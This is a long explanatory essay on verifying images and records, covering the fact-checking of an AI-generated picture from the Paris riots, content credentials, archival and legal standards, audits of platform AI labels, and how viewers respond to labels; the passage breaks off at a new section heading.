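Network Rail could settle the matter within hours because it had people to inspect the Carlisle Bridge and the authority to stop trains while they did so. People who want institutions to verify material cite advantages like these. An organisation can check an item once for everybody and reach officials and records that a member of the public can't. It is also identifiable, so people can demand a correction, sue it or stop believing it.

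Checking material once for everyone saves a great deal of work. During the Paris riots of October 2026, a picture of an elderly couple standing in the street in their underwear spread online. One post of the picture had passed three million views by 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Images of Elderly Couple Spread During France Unrest* (2026). If each view had led to a thirty-second check, viewers would have spent 25,000 hours in total.

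### Checking one picture from the Paris riots

The story began on the evening of 17 October, when Dominique Rizet, who comments on police matters for the French news channel BFMTV, said live on air that attackers had robbed a couple of about 80 at Place de la République and left them almost naked. Rizet was relaying a message from a police source. Lead Stories' *FAKE Image Of Elderly French Couple Robbed Of Clothing* (2026) traced the story to this broadcast, which showed night-time streets but no elderly couple.

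By 18 October, X users were sharing a picture as a photograph of the couple after the attack. At least eight news and fact-checking organisations looked into the story or the picture, including the Spanish site Maldita.es, in *No, esta imagen de una pareja de ancianos semidesnudos* (2026), and the Australian news agency AAP, in Summers, *Photo of couple stripped bare in Paris riots is an AI-generated fake*. Each of their tests answered a different question.

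| Test | Result | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Look for a SynthID watermark | Present | An AI tool had made or edited the picture, which could still have been a real photograph with changes |
| Upload it to OpenAI's Verify tool | OpenAI's tools had generated it | The name of the tool |
| Look for faults | Heads without bodies, a hand with four fingers, one pair of legs for two people | Some support for a wholly generated scene |
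| Compare the street with Paris | A bollard unlike the usual ones in the city | Some doubt about the place |
| Trace the first post | An Israeli account posted it on 17 October, with a flag marking it as AI content | An explanation of how a labelled picture became "evidence", since others reposted it without the flag |
| Ask the maker | The outlet behind the account told the BBC that it had used ChatGPT and no reference image | No real photograph lay underneath |
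| Trace the story | One message from an unnamed police source | The story was older than the picture and didn't depend on it |
| Ask the authorities | The Paris prosecutor's office had no report of such an attack | The attack remained unconfirmed |

The first two tests take about a minute, and they nearly settled the question about the picture. If the picture had carried no watermark, the fact-checkers would have had to rely on the faults, the tracing and the admission.

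Tracing leads only to the earliest post that can still be found, which may not be the first. The oldest post Maldita.es found was from 12:28 on 18 October, the day after the actual first post, which its owner has since deleted. The copy in the post Maldita.es found also carried Google's watermark, while a larger and very similar version carried OpenAI's. Somebody may have run the ChatGPT image through one of Google's tools, but nobody has shown this.

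The sentence was harder to check than the picture. Nine days after the riot, the fact-checkers knew how the picture was made and who had made it, but nobody had confirmed the robbery or ruled it out. Rizet told the newspaper Libération that the message had arrived at 20:47, during the broadcast, but didn't reply when asked to confirm the story. Paris police had not answered Maldita.es by 19 October. A search for the story would have turned up a magazine and a Belgian news site, both repeating Rizet. A reader can usually check a public claim by finding out who would know, but here the only person who might have known was anonymous.

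BFMTV also helped to spread the story. Its broadcast made an unchecked message more credible, and the picture then seemed to confirm the message.

Some of the repeated work was wasted, since a second organisation learns almost nothing by running the same image through the same watermark tool. But each organisation had different contacts. France 24 traced the first post, the BBC questioned the maker, and Summers could combine both findings with AAP's own. Lead Stories saved archived copies of a post and of the results from both detection tools, so a sceptic can check what it saw. Each article has a named writer and a date, and AAP's fact-checking team belongs to the International Fact-Checking Network, which accredits fact-checking organisations.

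These verdicts came too late for most of the people who saw the picture. Full Fact's *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI* (2026) appeared on 21 October, two days after the post had passed three million views. AAP published its check on 26 October, after an Australian podcast had passed the picture off as real. Its staff also had other material from the same riots to check, which Lee and Summers describe in *Fake footage of French riots spreads online* as a mixture of AI-generated clips and old footage from elsewhere.

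### Publishers that sign their own output

Publishers can vouch for their material in advance by signing it, so readers don't have to wait for fact-checkers, who start work after a false item has spread.

According to IPTC (2026), only approved cameras and programs can now sign a manifest, so the signature shows which tool made the file. The publisher adds a second signature, called an identity assertion, with its own certificate. Checking software that follows the specification must be able to look up that certificate on the IPTC's Verified News Publishers List.

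To join, a publisher fills in a questionnaire about its company and news output, and the IPTC decides whether to accept it. The certificate costs hundreds to a few thousand dollars a year, but most of the expense comes from building the signing into a newsroom's production systems.

The IPTC confirms that a member publishes journalism, but does not judge its quality or truth. Its list helps readers identify who signed the material, but they still have to decide how far to believe that publisher.

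A newsroom's own judgement matters most for pictures that strangers send in. Kaptur (2026), a trade site on visual technology, describes a workflow that more than 20 media organisations helped design. It keeps material from the public apart from material supplied by a newsroom's own verified sources, and staff must check the public material by hand before it joins the trusted stock. The organisation then signs at publication, not when the material arrives. If a newspaper used this method on a passer-by's photograph of a fallen bridge, its signature would show readers that the newspaper had accepted the picture and would answer for it, but not necessarily how it had reached that decision.

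France Télévisions already signs the video file of its daily news broadcast. According to the EBU's *France Télévisions leads the way with operational adoption of C2PA* (2025), the broadcaster puts journalists' names and the sources of footage into the manifest, and adapted its video player so that viewers can check it. A clip cut from the broadcast and posted elsewhere loses that protection.

Ukraine's public broadcaster, Suspilne Ukraine, faces many wartime fakes and is signing its original content, including news, sport, children's programmes and archive material, so that its audience can tell it from synthetic content. It has started with a test version for photographs and plans to add sound and video. Two professional cameras sign each picture as the photographer takes it, which is the closest equivalent to the chancery's control over a document.

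BBC Media Action, the BBC's international charity, bought Suspilne's two cameras and the software subscriptions with money from the British Foreign Office (CEETV, 2026), and a certificate company waived its fees. The cameras are a useful start, but much of what people see of a war comes from phones.

Larger organisations are also at an early stage. The Japanese trade site Media Innovation (2026) reports that the news agency AFP expects to finish a trial system for signed video in the first quarter of 2027. Kodera (2026), reporting for the Japanese site ITmedia on an October provenance summit in Tokyo, writes that Adobe's Premiere can preserve credentials but specialist news-editing programs can't. Most broadcasters therefore can't yet keep an unbroken record from the camera to the viewer.

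### What archivists need before they presume a record authentic

Unlike newsrooms covering the day's events, archivists have to vouch for material decades after everyone involved has gone. The European Broadcasting Union has begun to do this for the war in Ukraine. In November 2025 it opened an archive of more than 30,000 video and audio reports, as well as social media posts that journalists had verified, according to Advanced Television's *EBU to open digital Ukraine Archive* (2025). Lawyers, academics and human rights investigators can ask for access.

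The best-developed rules for digital records come from InterPARES, a series of international research projects that Luciana Duranti directs. The rules start from the fact that a computer stores the parts of an email separately and reassembles them each time someone opens it (Duranti, 2022, *Why a world gone digital needs archival theory more than ever before?*). Every viewing therefore produces a copy, and no original exists for an expert to examine. An archivist has to look instead at how people made and kept the record.

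The first InterPARES project set out eight conditions for the organisation that creates a record:

1. It attaches information to each record that identifies the author, the recipient, the dates, the business it belongs to and any attachments, and notes later technical changes.
2. It controls who can create, alter, move or delete records.
3. It has procedures to prevent loss and corruption, and to recover from them.
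4. It protects records against decaying storage and obsolete technology.
5. It fixes the form that each kind of record should take.
6. It decides which records someone must formally authenticate, who does so and how.
7. If several copies exist, it names the authoritative one.
8. When it hands records to an archive, it hands over the documents that explain them.

An organisation needn't meet all eight requirements, but the more it meets, and the more fully, the stronger the presumption that its records are authentic. If the presumption is too weak, the archivist has to verify the records, perhaps by comparing them with copies elsewhere, examining system logs or asking people who handled them. The archive then has its own duties, including documenting how it copies each record and what the copying changes.

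A council that runs a flood webcam could meet most of these conditions through ordinary good management. An archivist would have to verify a passer-by's photograph shared in a group chat from scratch, because it would meet none of them.

InterPARES gives digital signatures a smaller role than Content Credentials do. A signature protects the exact bits of a file, but an archive must eventually convert old files to new formats, which changes the bits. Duranti adds that certificates expire, typically after five years, and concludes that signatures can show authenticity when a record moves from one person to another but not as it ages. A time stamp deals with expiry but not conversion, so over the long term the archive has to offer its own custody and logs as evidence. Canada is among the countries that let people infer that a record is authentic from proof that nobody has interfered with the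 system holding it.

Archivists also call a forged document an authentic part of an office's records if the office treated it as real and acted on it. For example, a fake restaurant receipt that a company reimbursed is good evidence of what the company paid for, but not that anyone bought the meal.

### What an American court requires

Courts test evidence in public, and the opposing side has a reason to challenge it. Unlike fact-checkers, judges can order someone to hand over a phone and punish a person who lies under oath.

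The first test for evidence in US federal courts is easy to pass. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever offers an item must produce enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what they claim. If they do, jurors can usually see the item and decide for themselves, even if the judge isn't convinced.

Rule 901 gives examples of what is enough to authenticate evidence. A witness can testify that a photograph shows the bridge as the witness saw it. If nobody saw what a webcam recorded, someone can describe the system and show that it produces accurate results. Someone who knows a person's voice can identify it on a recording. Voice identification was reasonable when only a skilled mimic could imitate a voice. Software can now clone one from a few seconds of speech, so an honest witness may confidently mistake a fake for the real voice.

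Rule 902 lists items that need no supporting witness, because an institution has in effect already vouched for them. They include certified copies of public records, newspapers, and documents whose signers have acknowledged them before a notary. Since December 2017, a qualified person can also certify the output of an electronic system, or a copy of data from a device, usually by comparing hashes. A matching hash proves that the copy in court is the same as the file on the device, but that file may still be fake, and the other side can argue that it is.

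The judges, lawyers and academics who draft changes to these rules have considered two proposals on AI:

- The draft Rule 901(c) deals with fakes. A party who says that an item is an AI fabrication would first have to produce enough evidence for a court to find that it is. The party offering the item would then have to persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic, a higher bar than the present one. In May 2025 the drafting committee kept this text in reserve and didn't publish it for comment, partly because few disputes over deepfakes had reached the courts.
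- The proposed Rule 707 deals with openly machine-made evidence, such as a program's estimate of how fast a lorry was travelling. If no expert testifies, the output would have to pass the same reliability test as expert testimony. The committee invited public comments from August 2025 to February 2026.

Neither is in force, and Rule 707 can't take effect before December 2027 because changes pass through several bodies, including the Supreme Court and Congress. The rule wouldn't apply to a generated video that someone passes off as a real recording, though people sometimes describe it as a rule against deepfakes.

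The reserved draft has a sensible answer to the liar's dividend. Its first step requires evidence, so a defendant who merely says "that's a deepfake" would fail. That requirement may be too hard for poorer litigants to meet, since they can't easily hire an expert to show that a video is fake. States can act separately. A Louisiana law in force since August 2025 requires lawyers to use reasonable diligence to verify evidence before they offer it.

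In Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield, a housing dispute in Alameda County, California, the plaintiffs, who were representing themselves, submitted a video of a supposed witness. Judge Victoria Kolakowski noticed that the voice was flat and disjointed, that the face was blurred and showed little emotion, and that the expressions repeated. The witness was a real person who also appeared in a genuine piece of evidence. Kolakowski concluded that the video was a deepfake and dismissed the case in September 2025. The plaintiffs argued that she had suspected fabrication without proving it, but in November she refused to reconsider.

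The court reached its verdict largely by looking at the video. Tan and colleagues' experiment with evidence photographs shows that lay viewers, such as jurors, are poor at spotting good fakes by eye. A better video might have fooled this judge, but the other side could still have called the real witness and asked about it. That is the court's stronger defence, though many people in ordinary housing disputes lack both the suspicion and the money to use it.

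Losing the case was also a heavy penalty, and an anonymous account on X faces nothing similar.

### Notaries and the EU's qualified attestations

Civil-law countries, such as France and Poland, rely more on who issued a document. According to Duranti, their courts presume that a record is authentic if a public authority or its delegate, such as a notary, made it. Common-law courts concentrate on the record itself.

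The European Union has a digital version of this approach, the "qualified electronic attestation of attributes", which a 2024 regulation created. It is a signed statement that a person or organisation has a particular attribute, such as a degree or a professional licence, and it has the same legal effect across the EU as a lawfully issued paper certificate. Governments supervise the companies that issue these statements, and auditors inspect the companies at least every two years. If a company causes harm by failing to meet its duties, the law presumes that it was at fault unless it proves otherwise.

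This makes the issuer far more accountable than anyone who vouches for news pictures, but for a narrower kind of fact. An attestation could show that the engineer who signed a letter about a bridge inspection is licensed, though a reader would have to check the council's records to find out whether the inspection took place.

### Where institutions fall short

How quickly an institution can verify something depends less on its skill than on whether it controls the thing being verified. Network Rail needed only hours because it owned the bridge, while fact-checkers needed days for the couple in Paris because no institution controlled the facts. Courts take months or years, so they are better suited to disputes about money than to rumours during a riot.

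Verification also needs funding. Suspilne relied on donors for its cameras, and many fact-checkers have relied on technology companies. Meta, one of their largest funders, announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States. Pooling the cost makes checking cheap for each viewer, but one company's decision can then remove a service that millions of people use.

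Some of the places where people most need proof have the fewest institutions to vouch for it. A freelance reporter in a town under siege may have no company to enter on the IPTC's form. The InterPARES conditions are easier for offices with regular procedures to meet, and the civil-law presumption favours the state. If police beat somebody, the official report of the arrest has a presumption in its favour that the victim's phone video lacks. The EBU's Ukraine archive offers one remedy. Journalists there verified social media posts and stored them permanently, but this requires outsiders who take an interest.

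Many people don't trust the institutions that would vouch for material. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, a survey covering 48 markets, only 40% of respondents said they trusted most news most of the time. Asked how they would check a doubtful story, 38% chose a news source they trusted, 35% an official source such as a government website, 25% a fact-checking site and 9% an AI chatbot. Institutions were still the most common choice, but fewer than half of respondents chose any one type.

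In the United States, trust in the news also divides along party lines. Gallup found in 2025 that 28% of Americans had at least a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully and fairly, with 51% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans saying so. Confidence in the American judicial system was also low, at 35% in Gallup's 2024 figures.

"A news source I trust" also means different things to different people. The IPTC doesn't judge quality, so its list could include two newspapers that accuse each other of lying. Someone who distrusts a newspaper gains little from its signature on a photograph, but a signature could still show them that the newspaper really did publish a clip carrying its logo.

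## Whether credentials and labels reach viewers and change their judgement

A digital signature in a photograph's file helps lay viewers only if their screens show them something about it and they draw the right conclusion. Journalists and researchers have begun to test both conditions.

### From the camera to the feed

If a passer-by photographs the damaged Bedworth bridge with a Pixel 10, which signs the picture, the credential may be lost before the picture is posted. Mantzarlis (2025), in *The Indicator Guide to AI labels*, found that saving an AI-generated video on a laptop before posting it elsewhere removed the metadata that many platforms rely on. Cropping also removed it.

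Platforms may discard the credentials that reach them. The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) describes posting a clip from OpenAI's Sora on eight platforms, none of which kept its Content Credentials or let users see them. Adobe's Andy Parsons, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that some platforms do read the data but don't disclose the result.

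Platforms that tell viewers where an item came from may put the notice where few of them look. YouTube can mark a video "Captured with a camera" if its credentials support that, but the notice appears in the expanded description, which viewers have to open, according to PetaPixel's *YouTube's New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). AI labels, which tell viewers that AI made or altered an item, can also be hard to find. In *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026), Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues found that 40% of the AI labels on Instagram and 18% of those on YouTube appeared only in the description.

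A label also belongs to the post, so reposted copies can lose it, as the fake picture of the Paris couple did.

Watermarks survive posting better than attached credentials do. When Rijsbosch and colleagues posted AI files and downloaded them again, most of the original marks were gone, except those that OpenAI's and Google's own checking tools are designed to detect. A photograph straight from a camera usually has no watermark, so posting it can remove the proof that it is genuine, while a posted AI picture may stay detectable.

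### Uploading AI files to see what happens

The main audits all used AI-made files, so they test whether platforms warn people about synthetic material. They give only indirect evidence of whether platforms would pass on the credentials of a genuine photograph.

In the Post's test, only YouTube disclosed anything. Its label, "Altered or synthetic content", appeared in the description and didn't mention AI. One clip can't establish a rate, but Indicator published a much larger audit in the same month, October 2025. It published 516 posts containing AI images and videos across five platforms, which labelled 169 of them (33%). Pinterest labelled the highest share of images, 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label material from their own generators.

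Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 items made with Google's, Meta's and OpenAI's tools. Every platform except Instagram had improved. IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* attributes some of the remaining failures to differences in how generators record the use of AI and which records platforms read. Meta's generator used ordinary photo metadata, while OpenAI's and Google's used a C2PA manifest. Instagram seemed to read the ordinary metadata but not the manifests, and LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but couldn't parse the version of C2PA that Google used.

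Rijsbosch and colleagues ran a broader test on 21 September 2026. They made 17 realistic pictures and videos with ten generators and posted them on four platforms. After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%), although 15 of the 17 files carried machine-readable marks that free tools could detect.

| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 (Indicator) | Labelled in September 2026 (Rijsbosch and colleagues) |
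|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (images) | 82% |
| YouTube | about 50% | 63% |
| TikTok | about a third | 59% |
| X | not tested | 41% |
| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | not tested |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the two audits used different generators and the September figure for YouTube is based on eight videos. Instagram's rise is large enough that some of it is probably real.

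Membership of the coalition behind the standard was a poor predictor of whether a platform labelled files. TikTok had joined C2PA's steering committee in July, yet it labelled neither of the two OpenAI files, both of which had valid Content Credentials. X, which had left the coalition after Elon Musk bought the company, labelled both.

### Deepfakes that people actually post

An audit with fresh AI files is an easy test, since nobody has tried to remove the marks. Rijsbosch and colleagues therefore also collected 10,722 posts that the four platforms recommended in late August, and three of the team examined a random 500 by hand. Of these, 400 came from searches on subjects such as war, storms, police and Donald Trump. Among those 400 they found 43 deepfakes, of which 14 (33%) had a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be from about 20% to 48%. The median for all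 deepfakes in the sample with view counts was 160,000 views.

The true rate may be lower, because the team counted a post as synthetic only if it showed clear signs of it. They failed to identify five posts as synthetic that turned out to have AI labels, and they may also have missed an unknown number of convincing fakes that had no label.

Judging roughly from this sample, a missing label should reassure viewers only a little. About 11% of those 400 posts were deepfakes. If platforms had labelled nothing except the 14 deepfakes, 7.5% of the unlabelled posts (29 of 386) would still have been deepfakes.

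Advertisers may disclose even less. *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use* (Rijo, 2026) reports Resemble AI's count of Facebook and Instagram advertisements. Resemble AI sells detection software, and the figure is rough because it depends on how often that software is right.

Platforms are still changing their labelling methods. In November X began testing automatic detection and tagging of AI posts (Hutchinson, 2026, *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels*). Instagram is putting more of the responsibility on the people who post, Hutchinson reported on 2 December (2026, *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*). Asking creators to label their work is least likely to succeed with those who mean to deceive. It may also put honest creators at a disadvantage, since Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two studies in which labelled posts could attract less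 engagement.

### What viewers make of a credential

People often don't notice labels. Many of the 18 people in focus groups for *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng, Ritchie and colleagues avoided that problem by showing people where to click. They gave 595 participants in the United States and Britain a mock Twitter feed with nine pictures and videos. Participants rated their trust in each item and their agreement with a claim about it on five-point scales. They then rated the same posts again, this time with an icon that opened each item's signed history.

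When the history showed that somebody had doctored a picture by combining several images, agreement with the false claim fell by 0.8 to 0.9 points. Accuracy ratings for true posts rose by only 0.2 points if the feed also contained faulty credentials, and didn't change measurably if every credential was in order.

A trusted camera credential ought to count for far more than that, but nobody had told these participants how hard one is to forge.

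Faulty credentials misled participants the most. Feng and colleagues marked some credentials "incomplete", meaning that the signed history had a gap, and others "invalid". Participants' accuracy rating for one true news post fell 0.43 points more when its credential was "incomplete" than when it was normal. The rating for another fell 1.16 points more when its credential was "invalid", a larger effect than the full editing history had on the doctored pictures. Participants were confusing problems in the credential with problems in the picture. One suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with something like "unreliable source". On average, though, participants rated their understanding of the system at 4.1 out of 5.

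Only one or two posts had each kind of fault, so the exact effect sizes may not hold for other posts. No group saw the feed twice without credentials, so some of the change between rounds could have come from taking a second look. The comparison between normal and faulty credentials is more reliable, because some people rated a post with normal credentials and others rated the same post with faulty ones.

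### Labels and the posts around them

Höltervennhoff and colleagues followed their focus groups with an experiment on 1,354 people, half from the United States and half from the EU. Each judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the claims were true, and AI had made half the pictures. One group saw no labels, another saw a correct label on every AI picture, and a third saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts.

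Labels had the intended effect on false claims illustrated with AI pictures, which participants correctly rejected 84.9% of the time when the picture had a label and 82.1% when it didn't. But labels also made people less willing to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more willing to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. The researchers found no difference for true claims with real photographs.

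The researchers had hoped that labels might prompt people to think harder about each claim, but participants seem to have read a label as "false" and its absence as "true". The overall effect was measured with a statistic from signal detection theory, d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of true claims a person believes, F is the share of false claims they believe, and z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who can't tell true from false scores zero. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. For a person with no leaning towards belief or disbelief, this means judging about 59% of claims correctly without labels and 58% with them. The fall is tiny and only just statistically significant, but labels meant as a safeguard should have raised the score.

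Even the intended benefit shrinks at the labelling rates found on real platforms. If 1,000 people each saw a false claim with an AI picture, labelling every picture would prevent about 28 mistakes on these figures. Labelling a third of them would prevent about nine, or fewer if people became more likely to believe the unlabelled fakes. The group that saw some wrong labels relied on labels just as much.

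The extra belief in false claims with real photographs is more worrying, because miscaptioned photographs have been so common. Psychologists had already found a similar effect with fact-checking labels, which they called the implied truth effect. When some items carry a warning, people assume that the others have passed a check. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants. This weakens the case for the usual remedy of teaching people what labels mean.

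The side effects of labels are less certain than their benefit. The researchers couldn't find enough true claims with AI pictures in circulation, so they wrote true captions for pictures that had originally accompanied false claims. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with headlines that found no spillover to unlabelled items, so spillover may be stronger for pictures than for text.

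People can also believe a warning and still be swayed by what they saw. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with a total of 673 people. Participants watched a deepfake of someone confessing to a crime or a moral offence, in some cases after a warning that the video was fake. The video still influenced people who had received the warning.

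Results for text are mixed. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about four policy proposals. Of the participants who saw a label naming the author as human or AI, 94.6% believed it, but the labels made no significant difference to how far the messages changed people's views, how accurate they seemed or whether people would share them. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found in a representative British sample that an AI label made an article seem less accurate but had little other effect. Neither result suggests that a label helps readers tell true text from false.

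### What the law now requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, who build generative systems, have to make the sound, images, video and text that their systems produce detectable by machine. Deployers, who use those systems, have to tell people when they publish a deepfake. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which ended this week.

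According to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026), deployers have to label AI text only if they publish it to inform the public about matters of public interest. They don't have to label it if a person has reviewed it and somebody has taken editorial responsibility for it. A council could therefore draft a flood warning with a chatbot, have an officer check it, and publish it without a label. If it added a realistic AI picture of a flooded bridge, it would have to label the picture even if the officer had checked it.

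This distinction makes sense if a written warning is testimony and a realistic picture looks like a trace of what it shows. The council can answer for its words, but its approval can't turn a generated picture into a trace.

The Commission's guidelines define deepfakes broadly enough to cover a realistic picture of something that could plausibly exist, so the Saltwater Creek picture would probably count. But the Act exempts people acting in a purely personal capacity, so the Facebook user who posted it might have had no duty to label it.

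The accompanying Code of Practice, published on 10 June, is voluntary (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Its drafters accepted that no single mark is reliable enough, so providers who sign it agree to combine at least two where necessary, such as metadata and a watermark. They also agree to offer tools for checking whether their systems made an item. Deployers can use a common EU icon, or a spoken notice for audio. Those who publish satire, fiction or art can disclose a deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work, according to Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026).

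The checking tools still need a lot of work. In an audit published on 12 August, Indicator found public detectors for only six of thirteen companies and fooled all but one of those detectors.

Neither Article 50 nor the Code calls for social media platforms to display a provider's marks. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce risks to elections, public security and the like. It lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure but does not require them. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that neither the Act nor its public guidance specifies what a label should look like or which detection methods platforms should use.

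California will regulate platforms more directly. Since August 2026, its AI Transparency Act has required makers of large generators to put hidden marks in images, video and audio and to offer a free detection tool. The Act doesn't cover text. From 1 January 2027, large platforms will have to check for standard provenance data, tell users when it is present and let them inspect it. They also mustn't knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible. This ban addresses the failure the Post found on all eight platforms. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones will have to let users add provenance data to what they record.

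### Is it too early to judge?

In *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, the Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes Content Credentials, cites the Pixel 10, a Sony video camera and C2PA's programme for approving products as signs that credentials are coming into practical use. It also concedes that "user experiences must continue to improve". A Google spokesperson told the Post that adoption would take time.

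Parsons predicted in October 2025 that more platforms would display the data in the coming months. Indicator's next audit partly supports this, as it found that labelling had improved. There was much room for improvement: Gao and colleagues' *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that only nine of the 40 platforms whose policies it studied in 2025 said they looked for embedded marks or credentials. C2PA (2026) reports that TikTok has labelled more than 3 billion items using credentials, watermarks and creators' own disclosures, but this total doesn't show how many it missed.

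Time could get labels to more viewers, but it is less likely to make those labels improve viewers' judgement. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study, every participant in the labelled groups saw labels, and one group saw only correct ones, yet people still judged no better overall. Supporters can reply that viewers may learn, and the researchers think their results could differ in a few years, once people are used to AI pictures that illustrate true stories.

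An audit would help settle whether credentials and labels reach viewers. Auditors could upload signed camera photographs alongside AI-generated files and count how often a notice appears on the screen without a tap. They could do this before and after California's platform rules begin in January.

The other is an experiment that randomly assigns viewers to see the same feed with or without credentials. The feed would need to include difficult cases, such as genuine photographs with no credential, honest pictures with incomplete records, old photographs with new captions, and fakes that no platform has caught. Credentials should appear only as often as they do in real feeds. The experiment should use d′, or a similar measure of how well people separate true posts from false ones, because a system that made everyone more suspicious would raise scores on the fakes even if they were no better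 at telling true from false. It would also have to be large, since Höltervennhoff and colleagues could only just detect a change of 0.06 with 1,354 people.

If d′ rose in such a feed, credentials would be helping ordinary viewers even while most genuine pictures lack them. If d′ stayed flat after platforms had fixed delivery, credentials could still be useful to newsrooms, courts and anyone else who opens the file and reads the record, but ordinary viewers would still have to check pictures themselves.

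## What happens when attesters fail or true material has no attestation

A photograph's signature and a newspaper's assurance are reliable only if the signer or the newspaper does its job properly, and neither helps verify a true picture that nobody has signed or checked. Attesters can fail deliberately, like the monks who forged charters for their own archives, or accidentally, as Nikon did within days of starting to sign photographs on one of its camera models.

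### A camera that signed a fake

On 27 August 2025, Nikon (2025) released a software update for its Z6III camera that added a service for signing photographs under the C2PA standard, which the company promoted as making images more credible. Eight days later Nikon confirmed a fault. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025), the photographer Adam Horshack had found that one of the camera's functions could make it sign a picture it hadn't taken. He first got a credential onto a photograph from a camera that had no certificate. A few weeks later, his own Z6III signed an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane.

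The signed file was an exact digital copy of the generated picture, so Horshack didn't need to photograph a screen. The certificate was real, and nobody had altered the file since the camera signed it, because the generated picture was introduced before signing.

Nikon suspended the service. It was cancelling every certificate it had issued since the launch, and it emailed registered users that the credentials on their pictures "cannot be used as proof of provenance". But a camera that already had a certificate could keep signing pictures as long as its owner didn't connect it to Nikon's online service.

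The cancellation also had less effect than it should have, because the usual checking tools could detect a withdrawn certificate but didn't check for one by default. Horshack's fakes failed only when someone switched that check on, and heise online's *Lessons learnt from the C2PA debacle* reports that other checking sites went on accepting them. Horshack thought Nikon had done everything it could, and asked the developers of one tool to make the check automatic.

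### What revocation does to honest photographs

Issuers revoke a certificate to tell everyone to stop relying on it. Suppose a press photographer used a Z6III to take a signed photograph of a fallen bridge on 30 August 2025. Nikon's decision didn't change the photograph, but software that checks for revocations will now reject its credential along with the pug image's. The photographer may be worse off than a colleague who never signed anything, because viewers in Feng and colleagues' experiment trusted a true post much less when its credential was "invalid".

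Nikon had little choice. In the earlier invented example, a credential was strong evidence because 2% of genuine accident pictures carried one and hardly any fakes did. If a flaw lets forgers put credentials on 2% of fakes too, finding a credential doesn't change the odds that a picture is genuine.

A time stamp can keep a photograph's signature valid after the signing key is stolen. If someone steals a key in June, the issuer can withdraw trust in signatures made from June onwards. The signature on a photograph that an independent service time-stamped in May remains valid, and the thief can't get a May time stamp for a new fake. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* explains that software can therefore confirm an old signature even after the issuer has revoked the certificate.

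Withdrawing trust from a particular date works only if somebody knows when the problem began. Nikon's service had been vulnerable from its first day, so there was no safe earlier period. If the company had withdrawn trust only from 4 September, a fake signed and time-stamped on 1 September would have counted as valid. If a flaw went unnoticed for five years, a company would have to either withdraw trust from five years of photographs or accept the forgeries among them.

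If somebody tampered with one phone, Apple could revoke the pictures from that phone's sensor without affecting other photographers. Gregory counts this ability to recover from a failure among the design's main strengths. A fault in the servers that develop the pictures would be much harder to contain, because every Reference Image carries the same Apple signature. Developing the negatives again might repair the damage, but the phone deletes each negative 30 days after it is developed unless the owner saves it.

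A newspaper that catches one of its photographers faking pictures can go back through that person's earlier work, call the witnesses and withdraw only what it can't confirm. This is slow, but it avoids discarding genuine pictures along with the fakes.

### Who decides which signers count

According to C2PA (2025), its interim list was unofficial and the coalition kept it internally. The present arrangement is more formal. Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025) summarises a talk by Scott Perry, a governance specialist who helped to design the programme. A task force runs the programme, and C2PA's Steering Committee has final authority. Certificate issuers and the makers of signing and checking products sign legal agreements with C2PA, which provide for mediation and dispute resolution.

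Photographers lose the most when an issuer or camera maker is removed, but they aren't parties to these agreements. Some companies on the committee also have products that the programme approves. Nobody has shown that this has led to favouritism, and a published policy is better than an unofficial list. Still, a newspaper that distrusts large technology companies has reason to doubt the trust list.

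The programme at first relied on companies' own reports because, as Perry put it, "we don't have the mechanisms in place to hold organizations accountable". Perry expected independent assessments to follow.

The list of news publishers works differently. Under the policy IPTC updated on 2 November 2026, IPTC confirms who a publisher is, and a separate company, normally one of five named in the policy, issues the certificate. That company must confirm that the publisher is a real organisation registered in a supported jurisdiction. A certificate that a software vendor uses to sign for several publishers doesn't qualify, because listing it would make all the vendor's customers verified publishers.

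The IPTC removes a certificate from its list only in exceptional circumstances, such as a mistaken entry. Expired certificates stay on the list so that people can still check old material, and revoked ones may stay too. Under the policy, being listed isn't a reason to trust a revoked certificate. Software that trusted one for that reason would repeat the mistake that led to the pug image being accepted.

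The IPTC acknowledges that its requirements may be restrictive, partly to keep numbers manageable early on. A newsroom in exile that has lost its registration at home could easily fail to meet them.

### Signatures that outlive their mathematics

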